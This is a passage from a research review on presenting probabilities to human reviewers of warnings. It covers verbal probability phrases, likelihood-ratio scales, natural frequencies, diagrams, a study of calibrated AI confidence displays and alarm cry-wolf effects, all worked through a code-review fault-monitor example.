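The odds ratio is the likelihood ratio, so if people chose phrases by the odds ratio, "a great deal more likely" would always mean strong evidence, and a reviewer could apply the phrase to any base rate. Unfortunately, a fixed difference in percentage points fitted people's choices best. They called rises of up to about 9 points "a little more likely", rises of about 9 to 18 points "somewhat", rises of about 18 to 32 points "quite a bit", and anything larger "a great deal". The boundaries for decreases were similar, except that a fall from a high probability had to be much bigger to count as "a great deal less likely".

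The phrase therefore describes the size of the shift and not the strength of the evidence. Using their fitted boundaries, the monitor's flag, with its likelihood ratio of 18, would produce these descriptions:

| Before the flag | After the flag | Phrase for the change | Phrase for the result, from the list of eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.4% | somewhat more likely | improbable |
| 2% | 26.9% | quite a bit more likely | rather unlikely |
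| 40% | 92.3% | a great deal more likely | almost certain |
| 80% | 98.6% | somewhat more likely | almost certain |

In the top row, the reviewer would read on the screen that a fault is somewhat more likely but still improbable. That wording fairly describes 15.4%, but it could easily persuade someone to let the change through. With the costs assumed earlier, an investigation is worthwhile whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 5%.

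The phrases have the same fault as a display in percentage points: the order of two warnings affects how strong each one looks. The second check is weaker evidence than the flag, but if it comes after the flag, its effect is described as "a great deal more likely" and the flag's as only "somewhat". If the check comes first, its effect is described as "a little". A reviewer who used these phrases to decide which warning to trust would rank the two by their order of arrival.

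The fitted boundaries matched 72% of the choices, while guessing among the four phrases would match 25%. But the researchers fitted and scored the boundaries on the same answers, so the match would probably be lower for new readers. They also drew the pairs at random from 1% to 99%, so probably only about six of the 747 had both numbers below 10%. The rule is therefore least certain for rare faults. Elsaesser and Henrion say the pattern may be quite different below 1% or above 99%. They also suggest testing whether people can read a phrase and estimate the posterior, as a reviewer has to do.

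### One word, many readers

People also disagree about phrases for plain probabilities, which researchers have studied far more than phrases for changes in probability. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995), a survey for designers of AI systems, describes an experiment in which twenty people produced 111 different phrases for eleven probabilities. Individuals are also vague about what a phrase means. In another experiment, the typical participant thought "possible" covered a range of more than 50 percentage points.

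Readers' own idea of the base rate also affects how they interpret a probability word. In rain forecasts, US weather forecasters are allowed to use "chance" only for probabilities of 30%, 40% or 50%. When forecasters read medical statements, they took "chance" to mean 39% on average for a twisted ankle being sprained, but 18% for a flu injection having life-threatening effects. They did not apply the official definition to other subjects, even though they used it at work.

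When an updated probability is shown as a word, readers may count the base rate twice. Suppose a monitor calculates a 70% probability of a fault, already accounting for how rare faults are, and displays "likely". A reviewer who knows that faults are rare may read "likely" as 50%, adjusting for their rarity a second time.

Words convey the direction of a change well. Juanchich and colleagues found that people tend to call an outcome "probable" if its probability has risen from 30% to 60%, but "not certain" if it has fallen from 90% to 60%. But such wording also works as advice. When Teigen and Brun told people that a new migraine treatment had "some possibility" of helping, nearly all of them recommended it. Only a third did when the wording was "quite uncertain", although people took both phrases to mean about 30% to 35%. A designer who wants reviewers to decide for themselves would have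 to check every template for this effect.

Many organisations try to fix the meanings of probability words by publishing a table. NATO's standard, for example, defines "likely" as 60% to 90% and "unlikely" as 10% to 40%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, showed this table to people recruited online in the United States and Canada, then gave them an invented intelligence forecast about a group of civilians. The forecast expressed the probability as a word, a word with its range, or the range alone. Participants then estimated the probability that the analyst had in mind.

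| Format of the forecast | Best estimates inside the intended range | Estimates within a point of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

When the forecast used only words, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%. Many people may have answered 50% to mean "I don't know", but the numerical formats still did better after Mandel and Irwin removed those answers. Rereading the table helped readers of the word-only forecast, but they still did worse than readers of the numerical formats.

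Even so, nearly a third of the participants who could see the range gave an estimate outside it, so displaying a range doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Some participants may have been careless, and some may have substituted their own opinion for the analyst's.

Earlier experiments support putting the number in the sentence itself. Budescu and colleagues found that readers of climate reports understood "very likely (90% chance or greater)" better than "very likely" with a separate table to consult, and later replicated the result in 24 countries. Wintle, Fraser and Wills (2019), in *Verbal Probabilities*, compared four formats on 924 people using the US intelligence agencies' standard. According to Mandel and Irwin, the combined format did better there too. Mandel and Irwin's own study added a group that saw only numbers, and that group did just as well.

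All these experiments asked whether readers recovered the intended probability. None asked whether they knew how far it had moved.

### Verbal scales for the strength of evidence

Forensic scientists have tried putting the likelihood ratio into words instead. A scientist who finds that a shoeprint matches a suspect's shoe can estimate how much that should shift belief, but the probability that the suspect left the print depends on the rest of the case, which is for the court to weigh. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, give the scale recommended by an association of British forensic providers:

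| Likelihood ratio | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | weak or limited support |
| 10 to 100 | moderate support |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong support |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong support |
| 10,000 to 1 million | very strong support |
| Over 1 million | extremely strong support |

On this scale, the monitor's flag gives "moderate support" for a fault whether the probability was 1% or 40% beforehand. The second check gives "weak or limited support" whether it comes before or after the flag, and the two together give "moderately strong support". This corrects the main defect of "somewhat more likely". But the phrase no longer indicates whether a fault is now probable, and the reviewer needs a base rate to work that out.

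The boundaries are also arbitrary. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* points out that organisations have used such scales without published studies validating the terms. It cites a statistical scale on which a ratio between 30 and 100 counts as "very strong evidence", whereas the British providers would call the same evidence moderate.

A worse problem occurs at the bottom of the scale, where words can move readers in the wrong direction. Martire and colleagues gave mock jurors evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4.5, which should make guilt somewhat more probable. *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, an article from NASW, an American association of science writers, describes the results. Jurors who saw the number moved slightly towards guilt, but those who read that the evidence was "weak or limited" thought the defendant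 less guilty than before. Researchers call this the weak evidence effect. Readers may assume that anyone who mentions weak evidence has nothing better.

*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 papers and reports how often the effect appeared in a later experiment by Martire's group. It affected 64% of participants who saw words alone, 32% of those who also saw the whole scale, 38% of those who saw a mark on a line, and 13% of those who saw a number. If code reviewers behave similarly, a reviewer who reads "weak or limited support for a fault" from the second check may become more willing to approve the change, even though that result, coming after the flag, should make a fault more likely than not.

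At the top of the scale, people react too little in every format. Researchers measure this by dividing a person's odds after the evidence by their odds before it, which gives the likelihood ratio the person in effect used. Morrison and colleagues found that when experimenters presented a ratio of one million, the typical participant often used a ratio below ten. Teaching hardly helped. In a recent experiment by Thompson and colleagues, 7 of 232 people who heard an explanation of likelihood ratios updated as Bayes' rule requires, compared with 2 of 272 who did not hear it. (These counts leave out people who started at even odds and ended at the stated ratio, since they might simply have repeated the number.)

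Some of this caution is sensible. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match once in a thousand cases, its report can't justify a ratio much above 1,000, however rare the DNA profile. Thompson and Newman found that the weight 541 people gave to DNA evidence was consistent with their own estimates of the chances of coincidence, laboratory error and planted evidence, but that they gave shoeprint evidence less weight than their estimates justified. A reviewer who doubts a ratio of a million reported by a monitor may likewise be allowing for a bug in the monitor.

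Numbers can also mislead, because readers may mistake the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds. With the flag's ratio of 18, they would put the odds of a fault at 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%, when the correct probability is 15.4%. Among Thompson and Newman's participants, 86% of those who saw a likelihood ratio accepted at least one statement containing an error of this kind, compared with 26% of those who saw words. This gap may overstate the advantage of words, because the false statements resembled the numerical testimony and people may have agreed with familiar wording. In a later study by Bali and colleagues, the gap was only 93% to 84%.

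Morrison and colleagues conclude that the research does not show which format is best. None of the 17 papers tested one obvious format, a sentence such as "this warning is much more probable if the change is faulty than if it is sound", which puts the likelihood ratio into words instead of calling it "support". Format may also matter less in a full document. According to *Current state*, a review of research on DNA transfer, Bali and Martire found that format had no significant effect when people read an entire expert report.

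*A Logical Framework for Forensic DNA Interpretation* recommends giving the number before any verbal equivalent, and suggests that a short table of example priors and posteriors might work better than words. For the monitor's flag, the table could show 1% becoming 15%, 5% becoming 49% and 10% becoming 67%, and the reviewer would pick the row whose prior fits the codebase. The idea is attractive, but there is little evidence for it. When Nance and Morris gave jurors such a chart, 9% of them still appeared to confuse the ratio with the posterior odds, compared with 8% of those who had only the number.

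### The argument from false precision

People who prefer words reasonably reply that a number can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. A monitor that has reviewed only a few hundred changes can't justify the decimal place in "15.4%". Wallsten and Budescu report that most people prefer to give their own opinions in words for this sort of reason, although most prefer to receive other people's as numbers.

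They also found that decisions were about equally good on average with either format. In one experiment, people bidding on lotteries did slightly better with numbers than with words, winning 1.2% more and losing 4.7% less. Those participants had supplied the words themselves, but the averages were also about the same in other experiments, where one person described the chances to another. Rapoport and colleagues found less support for Elsaesser's hope that words would improve reasoning. When they repeated one of the studies behind that hope with closer controls, verbal and numerical updates were about equally accurate.

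Wallsten and Budescu note that decisions varied somewhat more with words than with numbers, even though the averages were equal, so two reviewers might treat the same warning differently. Words also changed what people paid attention to. When participants ranked gambles in which the larger prizes were less likely, they favored the larger prizes if the chances were given in words and the likelier prizes if the chances were given in numbers. Similarly, a reviewer who reads "possible data loss" might respond to the data loss and overlook how likely it is.

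A probability can also be given as a range. The numerical forecasts in Mandel and Irwin's experiment were ranges 30 percentage points wide, and people still understood them better than words. Suppose the monitor's designers know only that it flags between 3% and 8% of changes without faults. With a base rate of 1% and a hit rate of 90%, the probability of a fault after a flag is then between 10% and 23%. "From 1% to somewhere between 10% and 23%" conveys the uncertainty and shows the reviewer how far the probability has moved. Although Elsaesser and Henrion thought their phrases good enough to use, they advised that any real system should be able to supply the numbers or ranges behind them.

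## Do counts and pictures help people use the base rate?

A display can also replace words and percentages with counts of cases. People who see counts are several times as likely to work out the right probability after a warning, although most still get it wrong. The counts already include the base rate, so readers can reach the right answer without thinking about it, but they don't learn to weigh it. Results for pictures of the same counts are more mixed. Most of the evidence comes from students and members of the public solving written puzzles, but one small experiment used counts to show an AI system's confidence to people deciding whether to take its advice.

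### Ninety of 585 flags

In the code-review example, 100 of 10,000 changes are faulty. The monitor flags 90 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 sound ones, so 90 of its 585 flags are right.

Counts require less arithmetic than percentages. A reader given percentages must subtract 1% from 100% to find the share of sound changes, multiply 1% by 90%, multiply 99% by 5%, add the two products, and divide the first product by the total. A reader given counts only has to add and divide, using whole numbers instead of 0.009 and 0.0495, because whoever prepared the counts has already done the subtraction and multiplication.

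Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, give the example of an old physician in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 showed a symptom, and so did 95 of the 990 healthy people. When a new patient has the symptom, she needs only the 8 and the 95 to estimate the chance that the patient has the disease. She can ignore how rare the disease is because these counts already reflect it. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage conclude that neglecting the base rate is perfectly rational for someone who learns this way.

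The method works only if all the counts come from one population. Suppose a screen shows that 1 in 100 changes is faulty, and that the monitor flags 90 in 100 faulty changes and 5 in 100 sound ones. These figures refer to three separate hundreds. A reader who adds the flags and divides, as before, gets 90 out of 95, or about 95%, which would be correct if half of all changes were faulty. To get the right answer, the reader still has to multiply by the base rate to scale the two groups to their true sizes.

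Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested a similar format on 15 students at the University of Konstanz. Half the problems gave probabilities for one person, such as an 80% chance that a woman with breast cancer will test positive. The other half gave percentages of a group, such as 80% of women with breast cancer. The students used a valid Bayesian method in 66 of roughly 540 answers to the single-person problems and 60 of roughly 540 answers to the group problems. Mentioning a group made no difference, because the arithmetic stayed the same.

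Natural frequencies make it easy to take a base rate into account but hard to substitute a different one. A reviewer who knows that the base rate is 5% in one part of the codebase can't correct "90 of 585" for that part from those two numbers alone. The reviewer needs the whole breakdown and has to rebuild it with 500 faulty changes, 450 of them flagged, and 9,500 sound ones, 475 of them flagged. Of the 925 flags, 450 are then correct, or 48.6%.

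Counts can also give information that a percentage leaves out. If a monitor has raised 13 flags in total and 2 were right, the rate is again 15.4%, but "2 of 13" shows how few flags that rate is based on. The 10,000 changes in the example are imaginary, however. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, distinguish expected frequencies, which describe what should happen in the long run, from observed frequencies. Printing "90 of 585" after only 13 real flags would suggest a longer track record than the monitor has, so the screen should label each count as expected or observed.

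### How many people get the right answer

In their main study, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students at the University of Salzburg 15 problems on subjects such as breast cancer, taxi accidents and HIV tests. None of the students knew Bayes' theorem. Each student solved every problem in two of the four versions, a week apart. An answer counted only if it matched Bayes' rule to within rounding and the student's notes showed a valid method. The table adapts the four versions to the code-review example.

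| Format | The flagged code change in that format | Answers reached by a valid method |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | The probability of a fault is 1%. The probability of a flag is 90% for a faulty change and 5% for a sound one. | 16% |
| Probabilities, short version | The probability of a flag is 5.85%. The probability of a fault together with a flag is 0.9%. | 28% |
| Natural frequencies | 100 of 10,000 changes are faulty. The monitor flags 90 of those 100 and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. | 46% |
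| Natural frequencies, short version | The monitor flags 585 of 10,000 changes. 90 of the 10,000 are both faulty and flagged. | 50% |

Later studies confirmed the advantage but found much lower success rates. According to Weber and colleagues, a 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs put the average at 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, so about three in four people still got the wrong answer when given counts. An earlier conference abstract from the same project, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016), drew on 90 comparisons from 30 papers and also reported that many people struggle with counts. The Salzburg students may have done better because they had plenty of time, averaging 73 minutes in the first session, and because Gigerenzer and Hoffrage accepted answers with slips in the final division.

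People with professional experience also find these problems difficult. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report that physicians who read diagnostic problems stated as frequencies reached the Bayesian answer 46% of the time, about the same as the Salzburg students.

People who fail with counts often pick the wrong total. In the short count version at Salzburg, 97 of 446 answers gave the share of the whole population that had both properties. A code reviewer who did this would answer 90 out of 10,000, or 0.9%, and would probably let the change through. In the longer count version, 36 of 445 answers gave the hit rate. A reviewer who did this would answer 90 out of 100, or 90%, from the same counts.

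Some shortcuts that depart from the rule still give roughly correct answers. Some students divided the correct alarms by the false alarms instead of by all alarms, mostly when false alarms were far more common. Of the 20 answers reached this way, 17 were right within rounding and the other three were within four percentage points. For the flagged change, this shortcut gives 90 ÷ 495, or 18%. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also describe a shortcut for readers who have only percentages. If the event is rare, the hit rate is high and most alarms are false, dividing the base rate by the false-alarm rate gives a rough answer. Here that is 1% ÷ 5%, or 20%, which is too high but much closer to the correct 15.4% than to 90%.

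Weber and colleagues found that many participants who were given natural frequencies converted them back into probabilities and then got lost in the harder formula. They suspect that schooling causes this. German pupils spend years solving statistical problems with probabilities, and some may think that an answer worked out from counts isn't proper mathematics. Weber and colleagues compare this to a 1942 experiment in which Abraham Luchins taught people a complicated way to measure out water with three jars. Most kept using it when a much simpler way became available, and many could not solve a problem that only the simpler way would solve. If this explanation is right, reviewers with statistical training may be especially likely to convert counts back into probabilities and lose the help that counts give them.

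Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave a questionnaire to 342 college students and found that counts mainly helped those who scored high in numeracy, or skill with numbers. Professional code reviewers are probably more comfortable with numbers than the average student, and may benefit more than the meta-analysis suggests. We can't assume the same of people who oversee AI systems in, for example, a benefits office.

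These success rates exaggerate the problem in one way, since a monitor's software can do the division. A reviewer who reads "90 of the 585 changes flagged like this one were faulty" has nothing left to calculate. The puzzles test whether people can derive the posterior from its ingredients, a more demanding skill that reviewers need when adapting the number to a different base rate. The puzzles also don't ask what anyone believed beforehand. *Interactive Instruction in Bayesian Inference*, by Khan, Breslav and Hornbæk, mentions a proposal to call the task "statistical inference" because it usually includes no stated belief to update.

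### Evolved counting or visible sets

Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage favour an evolutionary explanation, often called the ecological rationality account. In their view, humans and other animals learned how often things go together by meeting cases one at a time, long before anyone invented percentages. Bumblebees, ducks, rats and ants all adjust their foraging to changes in frequency. If the mind's methods of inference evolved to take counts as input, then people's errors with percentages don't show that they lack those methods, just as a decimal calculator can still multiply even though it gives wrong answers when someone types in binary numbers.

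The rival explanation, the nested-sets account, is that counts help because they show which groups sit inside which. The 90 faulty flagged changes are part of the 585 flagged changes, which are part of the 10,000. Once people see this, they can work out which number to divide by which. On this view, any format that showed the nesting equally well would help as much.

Both accounts predict the main finding, so it can't show which is right. Both also predict that "90 in 100" and "5 in 100" won't help, because counts from separate hundreds don't resemble experience with a single stream of cases and don't fit inside one another. Cases in which people see the nested structure without the counts can help distinguish the two accounts.

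The short probability version in the Salzburg study gives the probability of a flag and the probability of both a fault and a flag. The second set lies inside the first, so people only have to do one division. The success rate rose from 16% to 28%, which shows that simplifying the structure helps even without counts. But the success rate was 50% with the short count version, which needs the same division. At first sight, this is good evidence that counts have an advantage of their own.

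But the two versions also asked different questions. Students who read counts filled in "___ out of ___", which they could do by copying two numbers from the text, while those who read probabilities had to produce a percentage. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage accepted undivided fractions, but this removes only part of the difference, because students could also tell from the two blanks that the answer consists of two counts. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* considers both the number of steps and the match between data and question as explanations of the benefit. Weber and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that counts help less when the question asks for a different format. Some of the 22-point gap may therefore come from how the question was asked rather than how the information was presented.

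The early results of McDowell and Jacobs also support the nested-sets explanation. They found that the advantage of counts shrank when both formats came with pictures, and also when both used the short version. Counts help less if something else already shows the reader how the sets fit together, which an evolved preference for counts would not obviously explain.

Differences between people provide further evidence. In *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer describe the evolutionary account as one of automatic processing and the nested-sets account as one of deliberate analysis. They found that differences in how people process information predicted who reasoned correctly, which is easier to explain if the task takes deliberate thought. Chapman and Liu's finding about numeracy also fits this explanation. In *Structural mapping in statistical word problems*,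 Johnson and Tubau likewise treat the task as relational reasoning. That fits the errors at Salzburg well, because someone who answers 90 out of 10,000 has read both numbers correctly but misjudged how they relate.

Reading "90 of 585" is a very different experience from meeting 585 flags over several months, as a defender of the evolutionary account could point out. But Gigerenzer and Hoffrage expected a written tally to work as well, since it needs the same simple calculation. Their point about the calculation doesn't depend on evolution, and it is the stronger part of their case. The two sides also disagree less than the dispute suggests. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage were attacking Kahneman and Tversky's work on base-rate neglect, but Navarrete and Mandel (2016) point out in *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* that Kahneman and Tversky had already noticed the advantages of frequencies.

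### What a picture adds

If people benefit mostly from seeing how the problem is structured, a good diagram should help. Researchers have tried many diagrams, and four of them suit the code-review example.

An icon array draws one small symbol for each case. The smallest population that gives whole numbers here is 2,000 changes, of which 20 are faulty. The array would highlight the 117 flagged changes, 18 of them in a colour that marks them as faulty. Two thousand symbols fill much of a screen. Drawing only the 117 flagged changes would save space and make the answer easier to see, but it would hide the base rate.

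A frequency tree starts with 10,000 changes and splits them into 100 faulty and 9,900 sound. The faulty changes then split into 90 flagged and 10 unflagged, and the sound ones into 495 flagged and 9,405 unflagged. The tree makes it clear where each number comes from. But the two groups of flagged changes sit on different branches, so the reader has to find both and add them to get the total of 585.

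A double tree fixes this by joining the branches again underneath. The 90 and the 495 lead down to a box with 585 flagged changes, the 10 and the 9,405 lead down to a box with 9,415 unflagged changes, and both boxes lead to the original 10,000. According to *How general is the natural frequency effect*, two yes-or-no events involve sixteen elementary probabilities. The nine different counts in a double tree are enough to calculate all sixteen, including the chance that an unflagged change is faulty (10 in 9,415).

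A unit square shows probabilities as areas. The designer divides a square into a strip for faulty changes and a strip for sound ones, then shades the flagged part of each. With a 1% base rate, a square 10 centimetres wide has a faulty strip only one millimetre wide, and its shaded part is nine centimetres tall. The shaded part of the sound strip is 9.9 centimetres wide and half a centimetre tall. The second shaded area is five and a half times as large as the first, but few people could judge that by eye.

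One of Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's participants invented a version that compares lengths instead of areas. He imagined all the cases as a beam and cut a piece from each end. With a ten-metre beam and the code-review figures, the faulty part is 10 centimetres long, and he would keep 9 centimetres of it. He would keep 5% of the remaining 9.9 metres, or 49.5 centimetres. The probability of a fault is the first piece's share of the combined length, 9 out of 58.5. The two lengths are easier to compare than a needle and a band, and the cuts follow Bayes' rule exactly.

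Weber and colleagues list studies in which trees, unit squares, icon arrays and diagrams like roulette wheels improved accuracy. An exception they name is a 2012 experiment by Micallef and colleagues, which used crowdsourced participants and found little gain from adding a picture to the text. Khan and colleagues, who also work with crowdsourced participants, are sceptical about static pictures too. They note that no type of chart has been generally accepted, whereas most researchers now routinely use counts.

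An earlier study by Khan's group suggests why the results conflict. People did better with pictures than with the usual text, but they also did better with a table that listed every value involved in finding the answer, some of which the usual text leaves out. In the code-review example, the usual text would give the 90 and the 495 but not their total, 585. A double tree would add that total as well as a drawing. The simplest improvement to a reviewer's screen may therefore be to print the total number of flags.

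Khan and colleagues then tested whether teaching methods would help more. In four experiments on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, they rewrote the breast cancer problem in plainer language, put the important numbers in bold, and revealed the problem in steps that participants had to complete one at a time. Some versions added a double tree. Accuracy was more than twice that of previous work, where about 20% of people typically answer correctly. Some participants had to assemble the double tree by dragging boxes into place, and accuracy fell in the interactive versions. But in an earlier study by Tsai, Miller and Kirlik, people who could show or hide parts of a grid of cases did better, so the kind of interaction seems to matter.

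The gain is impressive, particularly because an answer counted as correct only if the participant entered exactly 8 and 103. But Khan and colleagues analysed only 749 of the 1,107 people they tested, excluding everyone who failed an attention check, and this probably raised the success rate. They also used a single problem, and participants spent more than five minutes on it, which a reviewer with forty flags to check could not do for each one. The method looks better suited to one-time training than to the screen reviewers use every day.

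A picture that helps one reviewer may do little for another. Ottley and colleagues studied the role of spatial ability in these problems, and Weber and colleagues list spatial ability, numeracy and the ability to read graphs among the traits that affect performance. A team that wants to use a double tree could test it by asking its own reviewers for the chance of a fault at two base rates, with and without the diagram.

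### A test with AI advice

A reviewer usually starts with an opinion, sees what the AI system concludes, and then decides whether to change their mind. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) studied this in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* with 50 people recruited near their university. Most participants were young and well educated, and none were trained in diagnosing skin cancer.

Each participant learned five warning signs of skin cancer and then judged 15 photographs, three of melanomas and twelve of harmless moles. For each photograph, they answered "benign" or "cancer" and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw an AI model's answer and gave a final answer and a new confidence rating. They received no feedback during the task. The model classified 12 of the 15 photographs correctly.

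Cao and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. The first showed only the model's answer. The second added the model's raw confidence, which was usually too high. The third showed the answer with a corrected confidence, which was about eight points lower on average and roughly matched how often the model was right. The fourth showed the corrected confidence as counts. For one mole, people read that among 100 similar samples, the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 of those 72 would actually be benign.

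Participants initially chose cancer for 59% of the photographs, although only 20% showed it. They had read before the experiment that one in five Americans will develop skin cancer. That figure matched the base rate only by coincidence, because it is a lifetime risk rather than the share of suspicious spots that are cancerous. Participants may have leaned towards cancer partly out of caution, since missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm. They were right 53% of the time on their own and 67% with the model's help, compared with 80% for the model alone.

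The model's answer differed from the participant's first answer in half of all cases, and participants switched to the model's answer in 53% of those. People who use a confidence display well should switch more often when the model's confidence is higher.

| Display | Example | Did people switch more when the model was more confident? | Switched when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | benign | No | 8 of 18 (44%) |
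| Raw confidence | 82 | No | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Calibrated confidence | 72 | No | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Calibrated counts | 72 of 100 predicted benign, 51 of the 72 benign | Yes | 12 of 21 (57%) |

Only the people who saw counts followed the model's confidence. For the other three displays, the relationship was close to zero. The difference is striking, but it rests on about a dozen people per display. Cao and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each display and don't mention adjusting these regressions for the fact that each person gave several answers, so the result is probably less certain than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests.

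Counts also seemed to restrain overconfidence. When the model agreed with someone's wrong answer and the person kept it, their confidence rose by 13 points if they saw only the model's answer and by 10 if they saw the raw percentage, but fell slightly if they saw counts. When the model disagreed but the person's final answer was right, those who saw the calibrated percentage lost 13 points of confidence, while those who saw counts or no confidence figure at all gained about one. In that situation, counts only avoided the harm done by the percentage. People didn't find the counts any easier to understand, rating their understanding at 3.5 out of 5, between the ratings for the two percentages.

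No display protected people from bad advice. The differences in the last column of the table could easily be due to chance. With about twenty cases per display, the study could have missed a moderate benefit, but people did no better with the calibrated displays in this sample.

One melanoma shows why following a model's confidence may not be enough. At first, 86% of participants correctly called it cancer. After the model called it benign with a raw confidence of 94, the share fell to 46%. Calibration lowers a raw 94 to about 85, which means the model is wrong about 15% of the time at that level. Someone who gave the model exactly that much trust could easily have given up a correct diagnosis. The photograph contained evidence against the model's answer, but none of the displays helped people decide how much weight to give their own view of it.

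### Seventy-two, then fifty-one

The counts in the fourth display do not follow from calibration. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 moles a 72% chance of being benign, about 72 of them are benign. The model outputs the likelier answer, so it would classify all 100 as benign and be right about 72 times. The display should have shown 100 moles classified as benign and 72 classified correctly.

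In the appendix that derives the counts, Cao and colleagues assume that the model would call only 72 of the 100 benign, as though it chose each answer at random with a 72% chance of "benign". They then multiply by 72% again to find how many of those 72 answers are correct. That gives 100 × 0.72 × 0.72 = 51.8, which appeared on the screen as 51.

A participant who compared the two numbers would still have reached roughly the right figure, since 51 out of 72 is 71%. But someone who remembered the sentence as "51 out of 100" would have thought the model was little better than a coin toss. Multiplying twice also makes differences in confidence look larger. Confidences of 64% and 90% become about 41 and 81 correct answers in 100, so a gap of 26 points grows to about 40.

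This offers another explanation for the study's main result. People may have followed the model's confidence because the last number on their screen varied more from case to case, rather than because it was a count. Cao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which showing confidence as a frequency helped people calibrate their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. That makes it more plausible that counts really help, but it can't show how much of the benefit in the skin cancer study came from the inflated differences.

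A repeat of the experiment could separate the explanations by telling one group "the AI is 72% confident" and another "of 100 moles like this that the AI calls benign, 72 are benign". Both statements give the posterior, so neither group has anything to calculate. Natural frequencies help people solve puzzles by making the arithmetic easier, but that could not be the reason if the second group still followed the model's confidence more closely.

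## How should warnings of rare faults show their probability?

When faults are rare, most warnings are false, so reviewers can stop paying attention to warnings even if they read them correctly. The share of warnings that are right, called the positive predictive value, is 15.4% for the monitor in the code-review example (90 of 585 flags). Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that even very sensitive detectors often have a low predictive value. For half its flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, the monitor would have to flag fewer than 1% of sound changes instead of 5%, while still catching 90% of the faulty ones.

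Designers can cut false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but the monitor then misses more faults. According to Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk's *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, designers often choose a low threshold so that the system misses nothing, and the people who receive the alarms have to cope with the false ones.

### Ignoring some warnings, or all of them

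Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant. The students did mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. In every group, the alarm caught 80% of the faulty containers and went off for 40% of the sound ones. Only the base rate of faulty containers differed between groups, which moved the alarm's predictive value, the share of alarms that were correct, from 10% to 90%. The students practised with feedback and then saw the true figures for the alarm's accuracy.

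In the second half of the task, students whose alarms were right 10% of the time answered about 16% of them. Those whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time answered nearly all of them. Individual students had quite different habits, although these averages suggest probability matching, which means answering alarms about as often as they are right. Of the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered almost all of them.

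*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that matching was far more common. The study tested 138 students with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched, and about 10% took an all-or-nothing approach. The studies differ on how many people match, but in both, people left many true alarms unanswered, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

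Whether ignoring alarms is a mistake depends on how much worse a missed fault is than a wasted investigation. Manzey and colleagues gave students two points for a right decision and took away two for a wrong one, so students whose alarms were usually false scored best by ignoring them all. In the code-review example, missing a fault is twenty times as bad as investigating a flag, so ignoring every flag would be a mistake. Matching is a bad policy in both cases, because if all the flags look alike, either every one is worth an hour or none is. A reviewer who matches would investigate a random 15.4% of the 585 flags, opening 90 changes and finding about 14 of the 90 faults.

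Those students could not inspect the containers, but a code reviewer can open the file. When Manzey and colleagues let other participants check alarms against raw data, the cry-wolf effect became much smaller, even when checking took more effort. But the workload from an additional task did affect the result, so a reviewer with a long queue may behave more like the students who couldn't check.

### Overlooking a fault because it is rare

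A reviewer who opens the file may still miss the fault. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. These people had not been annoyed by alarms, and they looked at the images before reporting that nothing was there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives one explanation for some of these misses, that people get into the habit of answering "absent" before they have finished looking.

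Experience doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport screeners. Their targets appear in well under 1% of cases, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare ones, and these bursts also produced more false alarms.

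All this evidence comes from people searching images, and reading code is slower and more deliberate. If the effect carries over, the monitor reduces it by sending reviewers changes of which 15% are faulty instead of 1%. The earlier break-even point of 5% is correct only if an investigation always finds the fault. If reviewers miss 30% of the faults they look for, each faulty change they investigate saves 14 hours on average instead of 20, and the break-even point for investigating a warning rises to about 7%.

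### Splitting one flag into two

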